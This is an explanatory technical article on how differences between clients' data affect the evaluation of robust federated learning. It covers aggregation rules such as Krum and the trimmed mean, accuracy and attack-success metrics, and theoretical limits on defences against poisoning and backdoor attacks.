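# How differences between clients' data change the evaluation of robust federated learning

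## Federated learning, malicious clients and the two usual scores

Federated learning is a way to train a machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which merges them into one shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is good training data but often too private to upload. According to *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2023), Google uses federated learning for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank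 for predicting credit risk.

Federated learning also leaves the model open to sabotage, because the server never sees the clients' data and so cannot directly check that an update came from honest training. Robust federated learning aims to train a good model even when an attacker controls some of the clients. Researchers usually judge a defence by the shared model's accuracy on one test set and the success rate of an attack. Both scores are averages over test examples, and how well they describe any single client depends on how similar the clients' data are.

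*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two main forms of deployment, cross-device and cross-silo. In cross-device learning, the clients are phones or other small devices, up to ten billion of them. The server samples a small fraction in each round, and a given phone will probably take part only once, if at all. In cross-silo learning, the clients are typically 2 to 100 institutions, such as hospitals or banks, and most of them take part in every round. A malicious client hardly matters when it is one phone among millions, but one hospital among ten supplies a tenth of the updates in every round. Measurement differs too, because a server can ask a particular hospital how the model performs there but generally keeps no identifiers for individual phones.

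### One training round

Most federated training repeats the same short cycle:

1. The server picks some clients and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers (the parameters, written $w$).
2. Each chosen client trains the model on its own data. It adjusts the parameters step by step to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are.
3. Each client sends back an update, the difference between its new parameters and the ones it received.
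4. The server combines the updates by some aggregation rule and adds the result to the shared model.

Avent and colleagues put the usual number of rounds for a phone-scale model at 500 to 10,000, spread over one to ten days.

Whether averaging separately trained neural networks works can depend on their starting parameters. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two digit-recognition models, each trained on its own 600 images. The averaged model was bad when the two started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either original model. This is why the server starts every round by sending all the chosen clients the same model.

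The basic method, federated averaging, aims at a weighted average of the clients' losses. Suppose there are $K$ clients, client $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ training examples, and $F_k(w)$ is the model's average loss on that client's data. The goal is to find the $w$ that minimizes

$$f(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,F_k(w).$$

With these weights, $f(w)$ is the average loss over all the clients' examples. A client with 9,000 examples counts ninety times as much as a client with 100. Some researchers give every client the weight $1/K$ instead. *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), found that the literature uses the name "FedAvg" for both versions. Equal weights prevent a malicious client from gaining influence by overstating how much data it has. They also change the objective, so two papers that report the same baseline may have minimized different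 averages of the loss.

### Four ways in which clients' data differ

Let $P_k(x,y)$ be the distribution of client $k$'s examples, where $x$ is the input and $y$ is the correct answer. The data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) when every client draws its examples independently from the same distribution. Any departure from this is called heterogeneity, or non-i.i.d. data.

Experimenters most often simulate label skew, in which clients hold the classes in different proportions. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of hospitals that specialize in different diseases and so have different mixes of records. Simulations often produce label skew by dividing a standard dataset among clients in random class proportions (a Dirichlet split).

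Clients may also differ in their input features. Two people who write the same word will differ in slant and stroke width, though a reader would transcribe both the same way. Clients may also have different amounts of data, as when one person uses a phone keyboard all day and another rarely uses it.

The last kind is the most difficult because the same input has different correct answers for different clients. One user may label a sentence as positive that another would call negative. *Comparative Evaluation of Clustered Federated Learning Methods* (2024) gives an example from handwriting, in which one person's "1" looks like another person's "7". A single model can in principle learn to read every slant and stroke width, but if it sees only the image, it must get the ambiguous digit wrong for one of the two writers, however much data it has. Avent and colleagues therefore suggest that some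 form of personalization, with models adapted to each client, may be essential here. They also expect real datasets to mix several of these kinds.

### What attackers want

An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy on all inputs, or as many as possible. A backdoor attack trains the model to give a label the attacker chose whenever the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger, and to behave normally otherwise. In an example from Avent and colleagues, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them "bird". Afterwards, the attacker can add the mark to any picture of a green car to make the model label it a bird.

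Attackers can pursue either aim by corrupting the training data of the clients they control or by altering the updates directly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), who benchmark 15 attacks and 17 defences in *SoK*, observe that attacks on updates are mostly untargeted, while attacks through data typically have a specific target. The two aims can overlap. Avent and colleagues point out that an attacker might degrade the model for everyone except a small subset of clients, which looks like a targeted attack.

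### The mean, the trimmed mean and Krum

The simplest aggregation rule is the mean, and it has no protection at all. Take a model with a single parameter and five clients. Four honest clients send the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. The fifth is malicious and wants the server to apply −5, so it sends −29, and the mean of the five numbers is exactly −5. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general statement: if the server adds up the updates with any fixed non-zero weights, one malicious client that knows the other updates can force any result it likes. ("Byzantine" is the literature's usual word for clients that may behave arbitrarily; honest ones are often "benign".)

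The trimmed mean treats each parameter separately. It sorts the clients' values, drops the same fixed share from each end, and averages the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives this definition and proves error bounds for the method. If the server in the example drops one value from each end, it discards −29 and the honest 1.1. The remaining three values average about 0.97.

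Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, selects one client's update and discards the rest. With $n$ clients, of which at most $f$ are malicious, it scores each update by the sum of squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours among the other updates, then selects the update with the lowest score. In the example, $n=5$ and $f=1$, so each score uses two neighbours. Both updates of 1.0 score 0.01, those of 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02, and −29 scores about 1,794, so Krum returns 1.0. Krum uses only the nearest neighbours because, if all distances counted, several malicious clients could send extreme values to pull the overall centre away from the honest group, and another malicious client could then win by submitting an update at that centre.

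MultiKrum, a common variant, averages several of the best-scoring updates. It often does better than Krum in practice, but no one had proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They also gave tighter bounds for Krum.

The original proof for Krum, by Blanchard and colleagues, assumes that all honest updates come from one distribution, and the one for the trimmed mean, by Yin and colleagues, assumes this of all the data points. Honest updates then differ only by chance, so an update far from the others is suspicious, and an honest update that the rule drops is easy to replace.

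### Accuracy and attack success rate

Let $D$ be a common test set and $h_w(x)$ the answer that the model with parameters $w$ gives to input $x$. Accuracy is the share of correct answers:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(w)=\frac{\#\{(x,y)\in D:\ h_w(x)=y\}}{\#D}.$$

This number is the main measure of an untargeted attack. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) measures the damage as $I=A-A^{*}$, where $A$ is the best accuracy the shared model reaches over all rounds without an attack and $A^{*}$ is the best it reaches under attack. With realistic shares of malicious clients in phone-scale training, the damage was small even under the plain mean; in one comparison, the attacks reduced an accuracy of 82.3% by only 2% and 5%. Khan and colleagues tested harsher conditions, letting an attacker control 20% of the clients against the trimmed mean. Accuracy on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, fell only from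 98.7% to 96.7%, but on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 it fell from 82% to 50%.

Accuracy says little about a backdoor, because a successful one leaves ordinary inputs alone. Hence the second score, the attack success rate (ASR). Let $T(x)$ be the input $x$ with the trigger added and $t$ the label that the attacker wants. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR}(w)=\frac{\#\{(x,y)\in D:\ y\neq t,\ h_w(T(x))=t\}}{\#\{(x,y)\in D:\ y\neq t\}}.$$

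The condition $y\neq t$ removes test examples whose correct answer is already the attacker's label. *BadFU* (2025) applies it, but Wan and Chen (2021), in *Robust Federated Learning with Attack-Adaptive Aggregation*, divide by all attacked samples. They note that even an ideal defence then has an ASR equal to the target class's share of those samples. With the trigger on every example in a test set of ten equally common classes, a perfect model that ignores the trigger has an ASR of 10% by their definition and 0% by the formula above. ASRs from papers with different definitions are therefore not directly comparable.

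A defence should keep accuracy high as well as ASR low, because a model that gives every input the same label, other than the attacker's, has an ASR of zero but is useless. In Wan and Chen's CIFAR-10 experiments with ten clients, the undefended mean had an ASR of about 57% with one attacker and 91% with four. They also rank defences by a single number, accuracy × (1 − ASR). *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) still uses both scores, computing them centrally for the shared model after every round.

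### Why one average is enough when data are i.i.d.

Suppose that every client's test examples, and those in the common test set, come independently from one distribution $P$. Fix a trained model, and let $a(w)$ be the probability that it answers a fresh example from $P$ correctly. Client $k$'s accuracy on its own test data, $A_k(w)$, is an average of right-or-wrong outcomes, each of them right with probability $a(w)$. So for every client,

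$$\mathbb{E}[A_k(w)]=a(w)=\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Acc}(w)].$$

McMahan and colleagues state the i.i.d. condition in nearly these terms, with loss in place of accuracy. If clients receive training examples at random, the expected value of client $k$'s loss, $F_k(w)$, is the overall loss, $f(w)$. They define the non-i.i.d. setting as the one where this does not hold and a client's loss may be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the overall loss.

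Under the equality, any weighted average of the clients' accuracies has the same expected value, whether large clients count for more or all clients count equally. Clients' measured accuracies will still vary, but only because their test examples are random samples. At a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points for a client with 100 test examples and 0.3 for one with 10,000. Among a thousand clients with 100 examples each, the lowest measured accuracy will usually be near 79%, even though the model's true accuracy is the same for every client. On new test data, that client's measured accuracy would most likely be about 90%.

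The argument also applies to ASR, because a given trigger is equally likely to work at every client when their inputs come from the same distribution. It holds for untargeted attacks too, since each client's expected loss of accuracy equals the global one. Even Krum, which keeps one update and discards the rest, doesn't put any particular client at a disadvantage. Avent and colleagues remark that clients are interchangeable in the i.i.d. setting, so the update Krum keeps comes from the same kind of data as those it discards. The shared model may learn from fewer examples, but they still represent every client's data.

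The equality can still hold when clients' data differ. If clients differ only in how much data they hold, each still has the expected accuracy $a(w)$. Label skew, different input features or conflicting correct answers can make the expected accuracy vary from client to client.

Avent and colleagues say that the i.i.d. assumption almost never holds in practice. Yet close to half of the 50 defence papers that Khan and colleagues reviewed tested on i.i.d. client data, and only 22% used datasets that were already divided among real users. When clients' expected accuracies differ, a shared test set still yields only one accuracy and one ASR, and it is unclear which clients those two numbers describe.

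## What global accuracy measures when clients differ

The term "global accuracy" has no fixed meaning in federated learning. Stricker, Peregrina and colleagues (2026) found in *FLAM* that some studies average the clients' accuracies in proportion to their data, some count every client equally, and others test the model on a dataset that the server holds. *Clust-PSI-PFL* (2025) uses "global accuracy" for the average weighted by data size. The "global" measure in *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?* (2026) weights classes equally within each client, then weights clients equally. *FedAvg for HAR* (2026) uses the term for the performance of the server's model, as opposed to models that clients have tuned on their own data.

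### Three averages and whose interest they represent

Take a fixed model and $K$ honest clients. (Malicious clients stay out of the count, because nobody needs the model to serve them.) Client $k$ has $m_k$ of the $m$ test examples, and the model's accuracy on them is $A_k$. The server may also have its own test set with $C$ classes, and $R_c$ is the accuracy on its examples of class $c$. The three quantities are then

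$$A_{\text{balanced}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}R_c,\qquad A_{\text{pooled}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{m_k}{m}A_k,\qquad A_{\text{client-mean}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}A_k.$$

The first is accuracy on a balanced server test set, which has the same number of examples of every class, such as the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. This accuracy gives equal weight to each class instead of weighting clients. That suits a user who encounters every class equally often, but the federation may have no such user.

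Pooled accuracy counts every test example equally, so it suits someone who cares about the total number of mistakes, such as the company that runs the service. However, it only reflects that total if the sizes of the clients' test sets match how much each client will use the model. A hospital that joined last month may have few test records but many future patients, in which case pooled accuracy gives it too little weight.

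Client-mean accuracy weights every client equally and equals the expected accuracy for a client picked at random. It suits a federation of institutions that each decide whether to take part. Stricker and colleagues point out that when a few competitors train a model together, those who do not benefit may leave.

Pooled accuracy and balanced accuracy nearly coincide in the most common kind of simulation, which splits a dataset such as CIFAR-10 among clients by class proportions alone. Each client's pictures of cats are then a random sample of all the pictures of cats, and the two measures have the same expected value as long as the clients' test sets together contain every class equally often. Client-mean accuracy can still differ from both, and with data from real hospitals or phones all three can differ.

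The server can compute pooled accuracy without seeing any test data. Client $k$ gives $m_kA_k$ correct answers, so the size-weighted average is the total number of correct answers divided by the total number of test examples, $m$. Stricker and colleagues prove that this holds for any fixed model, but show that averaging fails for many other scores. One is precision, the share of the model's alarms that are correct. Suppose two clients have 100 test examples each. At the first, the model raises one alarm, which is correct, so its precision is 100%. At the second, it raises 99 alarms, of which 33 are correct, so its precision is 33%. The average is 67%, but only 34 of the 100 alarms are correct. In experiments with four clients on CIFAR-10, the averaged value of one version of precision was off by up to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. Clients can avoid this error by sending counts, such as the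 number of correct and false alarms per class, which the server adds up before calculating the score.

Stricker and colleagues recommend weighting clients in the reported score the same way the training objective weights them. Otherwise, a model may reach the best possible value of its objective and still appear from its score to have fallen short. Matching the weights is a sensible way to check whether training worked, but it doesn't show whether the model is good enough for a small client, because that client has very little influence on an objective weighted by data size.

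### Two defences, two winners

Suppose two defences are tested on ten honest clients. Eight clients have 1,000 test examples each and two have 100 each. With defence A, the model is 92% accurate at every large client and 40% accurate at both small ones. With defence B, it is 89% accurate at every large client and 80% accurate at both small ones.

| Measure | Combined weight of the two small clients | Defence A | Defence B |
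|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled accuracy | 2.4% | 90.7% | 88.8% |
| Client-mean accuracy | 20% | 81.6% | 87.2% |
| Balanced server test set (see below) | 10% | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| Worst-client accuracy | 100% | 40% | 80% |

The result on a balanced server test set depends on the share of classes each group of clients holds, as well as on the client accuracies. The row in the table assumes ten classes, with one held by the small clients and the other nine held in equal amounts by the large clients. If the small clients' class were one of twenty, its weight would fall to 5% and A would score higher. A scores higher whenever the small clients' weight is below 3/43, or about 7%, because it gains 3 points at the large clients and loses 40 at the small ones.

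A gives 240 more correct answers than B at the large clients and 80 fewer at the small ones, and this net gain of 160 is a real argument for A. But the pooled ranking also depends on how many examples the small clients happened to set aside for testing. If each small client had set aside 300 instead of 100, the two models would tie at 88.4%.

Something similar happens with measured scores. In *Federated Learning in the Wild*, Doriguzzi-Corin, Cretti and colleagues (2025) compared seven methods of training a model to detect the floods of network traffic that attackers use to knock services offline. None of the 15 clients was malicious. Each had normal traffic and one type of flood, and their test sets ranged from 40 to 182,791 examples. The score was F1, which combines precision with the share of floods detected. The mean of the clients' F1 scores was 0.978 with the method FLAD, which gives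 extra training to clients where the model does badly, and 0.877 with another method, FedSBS.

Weighting the same scores by test-set size eliminates FLAD's ten-point advantage and puts FedSBS slightly ahead, at about 0.986 to 0.980. That narrow lead is uncertain because the published scores are rounded and averaging clients' F1 scores doesn't give exactly the F1 score on their combined data. FedSBS scored only 0.07 at the smallest client, whose score makes up one fifteenth of the weight in the client mean but only about one part in 13,000 in the size-weighted average.

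A client's size alone is a poor guide to how well a shared model will serve it. *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025) used five hospital departments as clients, with the emergency department supplying most of the training data. The shared model was worst at ranking patients by risk in general medicine, one of the two smallest departments, but it had no such problem in cardiology, which was of similar size. The benchmark attributes the difference to general medicine's unusual patients.

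### What defence papers report

Evaluations of defences rarely report each client's accuracy, which would let readers calculate more than one average. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 50 defence papers in *Decoding FL Defenses*, an extension of their earlier study of pitfalls, and found that only two (4%) evaluated the model client by client.

They then ran their own experiment on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters and digits already divided by writer. They used 300 writers as clients, made 60 of them malicious in the attacked runs, and combined updates with the trimmed mean. Without an attack, global accuracy was 82%, and individual clients' accuracies were scattered around that figure. Under attack, global accuracy fell to 66%, and most clients' accuracies were below that.

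An average can be higher than most of the values in it. This happens if large clients do better than small ones and get more weight, or if a minority of clients does much better than the rest. Khan and colleagues plot the clients in order of accuracy but don't show their sizes, so either explanation could be right. Some of the scatter must also be sampling error, since a FEMNIST writer has only about 200 images on average. Still, the 66% is higher than the accuracy of a typical client.

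Khan and colleagues repeated the exercise with FedRecover, a method that repairs a poisoned model after the server has identified the malicious clients. It uses stored updates to estimate how training would have gone without those clients. The repair raised global accuracy from 66% to 74%. When they assumed that the server had missed half of the malicious clients and wrongly excluded half of the honest ones, every client's accuracy ended up below 66%, the global accuracy before the repair.

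### How a common class can hide an attack

Differences between classes can distort an average just as differences between clients can. Khan and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, using the trimmed mean to combine their updates. They first used the standard balanced data, then removed 90% of the training images from every class except class 0, which left 5,000 images of class 0 and 500 of each other class. The attack pushes the model in the opposite direction to the honest clients' average update. Overall accuracy is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly. Mean per-class accuracy is the average of the ten class accuracies, so it equals accuracy on a balanced test set.

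| | Balanced data: no attack | Balanced data: attack | Imbalanced data: no attack | Imbalanced data: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 70.8% | 42.7% | 68% | 48% |
| Mean per-class accuracy | 70.8% | 42.7% | 52% | 27% |
| Accuracy on class 0 | 75.8% | 17.3% | 86.2% | 64.3% |

Under attack, the imbalanced system does better on overall accuracy. It loses 20 points, compared with 28 for the balanced system, and ends up higher. But its mean per-class accuracy falls to 27%, far below the balanced system's 42.7%. It still loses slightly fewer points on this measure (25 against 28), but because it started lower, the attack removes almost half of its accuracy, compared with 40% for the balanced system.

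The reason is the weight of class 0, the one class on which the attacked model still does fairly well. The two measures can only differ if the test set is imbalanced too. If it has the same ten-to-one ratio as the training set, class 0 makes up 10/19 of it, or 53%, instead of the usual 10%. The figures without an attack fit this well, since the other nine classes average about 48% and $0.53\times 86.2+0.47\times 48$ is about 68. Under attack, the same calculation gives about 45%, somewhat below the reported 48%.

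On such a test set, a model that labels every image as class 0 would have an overall accuracy of 53%, higher than the attacked model's 48%, but a mean per-class accuracy of only 10%. An attack that pushes the model towards predicting the most common class can therefore do a lot of damage before overall accuracy reflects it.

Khan and colleagues conclude that attacks affect dominant classes less. One dominant class in one dataset is weak evidence for a general rule, especially since class 0 was unusually vulnerable in the balanced run, where it lost 58 points. The arithmetic of the weights does not depend on their conclusion.

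Under label skew, these differences in class accuracy lead to different accuracies for different clients. If the clients' images of each class are alike, a client that has only class 0 would get about 64% accuracy after the attack, while a client with equal amounts of the other nine classes would get about 23%. Mean per-class accuracy shows that accuracy has dropped on some classes, but which clients are affected depends on which classes each client holds.

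### When clients want different answers

In all the examples so far, a better model could in principle have served every client. No single model can do this when clients want different answers to the same input, as with the two writers whose "1" and "7" look alike. *Global Layers* (2023) gives a toy example with two clients and two classes, in which one client's class probabilities are the exact reverse of the other's. Training a single model on the average of their losses pushes it towards a fifty-fifty guess on every input, which is useless to both clients.

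Suppose that both clients see the same inputs and that each has one definite answer to every input. The two accuracies then always add up to 100%, so client-mean accuracy is 50% for every model, whether it is always right for the first client and always wrong for the second or right half the time for each. Pooled accuracy is higher for models that favour the larger client. If that client holds 90% of the test examples, the highest possible pooled accuracy is 90%, which a model can reach only by getting all of the smaller client's examples wrong. The highest possible worst-client accuracy is 50%.

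A server test set does not solve this problem, because it allows only one correct answer per input, and that answer has to follow someone's labeling convention. If the labels follow the first client's convention, a model can score 100% while failing the second client completely.

Brännvall (2026) measured the effect in *Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics* by testing each client on its own version of the task. In one experiment, two groups of clients had CIFAR-10 images but numbered the ten classes differently. One shared model trained with federated averaging reached 40.8% accuracy, while a separate model for each group reached 79.5%. The shared model scored about half as high, as one would expect if it can match only one group's labels on most images. With two ways of grouping the clothes in Fashion-MNIST, the scores were 67.1% and 95.0%. This smaller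 gap would be expected if the two groupings agreed on some of the items.

These limits apply to a model that is given only the input. Brännvall also gave one shared model a short numerical summary of the client's training data along with each image. That model scored 80.8% and 95.0% on the same two tasks, which matched the accuracy of separate models. With the summary, identical images from clients with different conventions were no longer identical inputs. Brännvall trained the model on pooled data to isolate this effect, so the result doesn't establish how well it would train in a real federation.

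When two clients want exactly opposite answers, as in the toy example, reweighting can help one only at the other's expense. Preferences often conflict only partly, and then the weights used in training can matter more. *APPA* (2026) studies groups that jointly train a language model on their members' judgements of its answers. Averaging the groups' ratings serves some groups poorly, while maximizing the lowest rating reduces overall quality. *APPA* instead shifts weight during training towards groups that have been doing badly. This improved the result for the worst-served group by up to 28% over plain averaging, and in most tests overall quality was higher than when training maximized the lowest rating.

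### Clients who never trained

A model for phones will mostly serve people whose phones never took part in training. None of the averages above covers them if all the test data come from participants. Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, treat clients as random draws from a large population $\mathcal{P}$, and each client $c$ as having its own data distribution $\mathcal{D}_c$. If $f(w;\xi)$ is the loss of the model $w$ on example $\xi$, the quantity to minimize is

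$$F(w)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\mathcal{P}}\Big[\rho_c\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{D}_c}\big[f(w;\xi)\big]\Big].$$

The weight $\rho_c$ can again be the same for every client or proportional to the client's data.

A model can fall short of its training performance in two ways. The out-of-sample gap is the difference between its loss on the participants' training data and its expected loss on fresh data from the same participants. The participation gap is the difference between its expected loss on fresh data from participants and its expected loss on data from clients who never took part. If all clients have the same distribution and weight, the participation gap is zero. Later theory, such as *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025), also separates these two gaps.

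To measure both gaps, Yuan and colleagues first set aside some of the clients, for example 20%, and then some of the data of each remaining client. Most earlier studies had done only one of the two, which cannot separate the gaps. These are their accuracies for federated training, averaged with weights proportional to data size:

| Task | Participants, new data | New clients |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (EMNIST-10) | 99.6% | 98.9% |
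| Handwritten digits and letters (EMNIST-62) | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.3% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.2% | 54.2% |
| Next character in Shakespeare | 56.5% | 56.2% |
| Next word on Stack Overflow | 25.5% | 25.2% |

The gap has the same direction in all six tasks but never exceeds 3 points. The CIFAR-100 figure comes from only 20 held-out clients. Training the same models centrally on the participants' combined data leaves similar gaps, so differences between clients cause the gap, not the federated method.

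The gap between participants and new clients is wider among the clients with the lowest accuracy than it is on average. On handwritten digits, accuracy at the 5th percentile was 100% for participants and 91.7% for new clients, a gap of 8.3 points, while the averages differed by 0.7 points.

The model did better with more participants, even when the total amount of training data was held constant and each client therefore contributed fewer examples. Data from another writer add a new handwriting style, which more pages from the same writer do not.

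The participation gap almost disappears in the usual simulations. When Yuan and colleagues divided the digits among artificial clients by class proportions, the clients' class mixes differed more than those of the real writers, yet new clients did about as well as participants. Their explanation is that each artificial client's sevens are a random sample of everybody's sevens, so a new client brings only a new mixture of familiar images. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images have no natural owners, they therefore grouped similar-looking images within each class and gave each client matching groups from different classes, and the gap reappeared. A defence tested only on a Dirichlet split may therefore seem to serve newcomers as well as participants, even if it would not do so among real users.

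None of these runs included malicious clients, so they don't show whether an attack, or a defence against it, widens the gap. Researchers could test this for phones with the same two-way division of clients and data, provided that the held-out clients are honest and resemble the model's future users. This method is less useful for hospitals, because holding out a fifth of the clients in a federation of ten leaves only two on which to measure the gap.

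## What heterogeneity does to robustness guarantees and baselines

Differences between clients' data weaken the defences themselves. Krum and the trimmed mean limit the influence of updates that lie far from the rest, which is reasonable when honest updates differ only by chance. But an honest client with rare data also sends such updates. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) points out that the server cannot tell whether a strange update is an attack, which it should ignore, or a valuable source of specialized data, which it should keep. The paper uses this observation to prove that no defence can always find the best model for the honest clients.

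### Two problems that look the same to the server

Take a model with a single parameter $w$ and ten clients. Client $k$'s loss is $\tfrac12(w-a_k)^2$, so the client is best served by $w=a_k$. For nine of the clients $a_k=0$, and for the tenth $a_k=10$. The server knows that at most one client in ten is malicious, but not whether any of them is. Two situations fit what it sees:

- All ten clients are honest, and the tenth is, say, a hospital with unusual patients. The average loss of the ten honest clients is lowest at $w=1$.
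- The tenth client is malicious and behaves exactly as if its data favoured $w=10$. The average loss of the nine honest clients is lowest at $w=0$.

In every round, the server receives the same ten updates in both situations, so any training method ends with the same $w$ in both. If it ends at 0, the average loss is at its minimum when the tenth client is malicious, but 0.5 above its minimum when that client is honest. Ending at 1 reverses these results. The best compromise is $w=0.5$, where the average loss is $\tfrac12\times0.5^2=0.125$ above its minimum in both situations. Any other value does worse in one of them.

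Neither longer training nor more data from each client helps, because the malicious client can keep imitating an honest one. Outside information can help. Karimireddy and colleagues mention earlier methods that overcome the problem when the server has the entire training set, as it may when it rents computers in a public cloud. In federated learning, however, the data stay with the clients.

An attacker can exploit the server's uncertainty without inventing any data. In Karimireddy and colleagues' "mimic" attack, all the malicious clients copy the updates of one honest client. The copies are as plausible as the original, so the server cannot filter them out, and the copied client's data gain weight relative to the other clients' data. They tested the attack on handwritten digits with 5 malicious clients out of 25. With i.i.d. data, Krum still reached 90.4% accuracy. When they sorted the digits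 by class before dividing them among the honest clients, Krum reached only 37.3%, while the undefended mean reached 92.7%.

### The lower bound

The general result needs a measure of how much clients differ. The gradient of client $k$'s loss, $\nabla F_k(w)$, is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and its length is the steepness of the rise. A client that takes one small training step sends an update in the opposite direction. Let $H$ be the set of honest clients and $\bar F(w)$ the plain average of their losses. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that for every $w$,

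$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k\in H}\big\|\nabla F_k(w)-\nabla\bar F(w)\big\|^2\le\zeta^2.$$

The number $\zeta^2$ is an upper bound on the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the mean honest gradient. It can be zero only if all honest clients have the same gradient at every point.

They prove that for any training method there is a set of clients, at least a share $1-\delta$ of them honest, for which the method's final model $\hat w$ satisfies

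$$\mathbb{E}\big[\bar F(\hat w)\big]-\min_w\bar F(w)\ \ge\ c\,\frac{\delta\zeta^2}{\mu}.$$

The left side is the amount by which the honest clients' average loss exceeds its minimum, averaged over any random choices the method makes. On the right, $\delta$ is the largest share of clients that may be malicious, and $\mu$ is the least curvature of the honest losses, which measures how sharply they bend upwards around their minimum. The constant $c$ does not depend on the other quantities. The proof repeats the ten-client example with general numbers and gives $c=1/8$. The paper's appendix has 1/4 because it drops a factor of one half, but this error doesn't affect the theorem. In the example, $\delta=0.1$, $\zeta^2=10$ and $\mu=1$, so the right side is again 0.125.

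The bound is zero if either $\delta$ or $\zeta$ is zero, so this error requires both malicious clients and heterogeneity. When every client is honest, the plain mean works even if their data differ. Karimireddy and colleagues also show that a good aggregation rule, combined with averaging each client's gradients over time, leaves an error of the same order, $\delta\zeta^2$, measured by the squared length of the gradient, so nobody can raise the lower bound by more than a constant factor.

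Training can avoid the bound if one model can fit every honest client's training data at once, as very large neural networks often can. Near such a model, all the honest gradients shrink to zero, so honest updates become more alike and an attack stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the exact optimum, provided that the share of malicious clients is small enough. However, fitting each client's training data does not guarantee that the model will do well on that client's new data, and a larger network doesn't help when clients want different answers to the same input.

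### A limit on the share of malicious clients

A single cap $\zeta^2$ for every $w$ is a strong assumption. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that it fails even for least-squares regression. The counterexample has two clients and one parameter. The first client's loss is $\tfrac12w^2$, with gradient $w$, and the second's is constant, with gradient 0. Each gradient differs from the mean by $w/2$, so the average squared distance is $w^2/4$, which exceeds any cap once $w$ is large enough.

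They use a looser condition, called (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity, which lets the differences grow with the mean gradient:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k\in H}\big\|\nabla F_k(w)-\nabla\bar F(w)\big\|^2\le G^2+B^2\,\big\|\nabla\bar F(w)\big\|^2.$$

$G^2$ limits the disagreement at the best shared model, where the mean gradient is zero. $B$ limits how fast the disagreement grows as the model moves away from it. For the two clients above, the squared mean gradient is also $w^2/4$, so they satisfy the condition with $G=0$ and $B=1$.

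Suppose that $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious. Allouah and colleagues prove that a method can guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in the honest clients' average loss only if

$$\frac{f}{n}<\frac{1}{2+B^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\varepsilon\ \ge\ \frac{G^2}{8\mu}\times\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}.$$

Before this result, the known limit on the share of malicious clients was one half. The table gives the new limit for a federation of 20 clients.

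| $B$ | Limit on the malicious share | Most malicious clients out of 20 | Factor $f/(n-(2+B^2)f)$ with 3 malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 9 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 6 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 3 | 1.5 |

With three malicious clients and the same $G$, the smallest error that any method can guarantee is seven times as large at $B=2$ as at $B=0$. With four malicious clients at $B=2$, no guarantee is possible.

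An example with three clients shows where the limit comes from. The first has the loss $\tfrac12(w-z)^2$, which is smallest at $w=z$, the second has a loss that is smallest at $w=0$, and the third has a constant loss. The third client is honest, and one of the other two is malicious. The best model for the two honest clients is $z$ if the second client is malicious and 0 if the first is, but the third client's updates contain no evidence about which case holds. Both possible honest pairs satisfy the condition with $G=0$ and $B=1$ no matter how far $z$ is from 0, so the error has no upper limit. One client in three is malicious here, which is exactly the share at which guarantees end for $B=1$, according to the theorem.

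The full proof puts $f$ clients on each side of the dispute, and the outcome barely affects the loss of the remaining $n-2f$. An honest majority is therefore not enough if the disputed part of the model barely affects the loss of most of its members. Something similar could happen in a federation where only two hospitals treat a certain rare disease, because the other hospitals would have almost no data for checking an update about that disease.

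Allouah and colleagues also looked for a breaking point experimentally. They trained a simple digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding images of only one digit, and added between one and nine malicious clients that reversed the direction of their updates. Four aggregation rules, including Krum and the trimmed mean, all failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. The older theory sets the limit at one half, so it could not explain these failures. But one cannot calculate $B$ from the observed threshold, because the limit that depends on $B$ applies to the best possible method, and Allouah and colleagues knew of no aggregation rule that reaches it.

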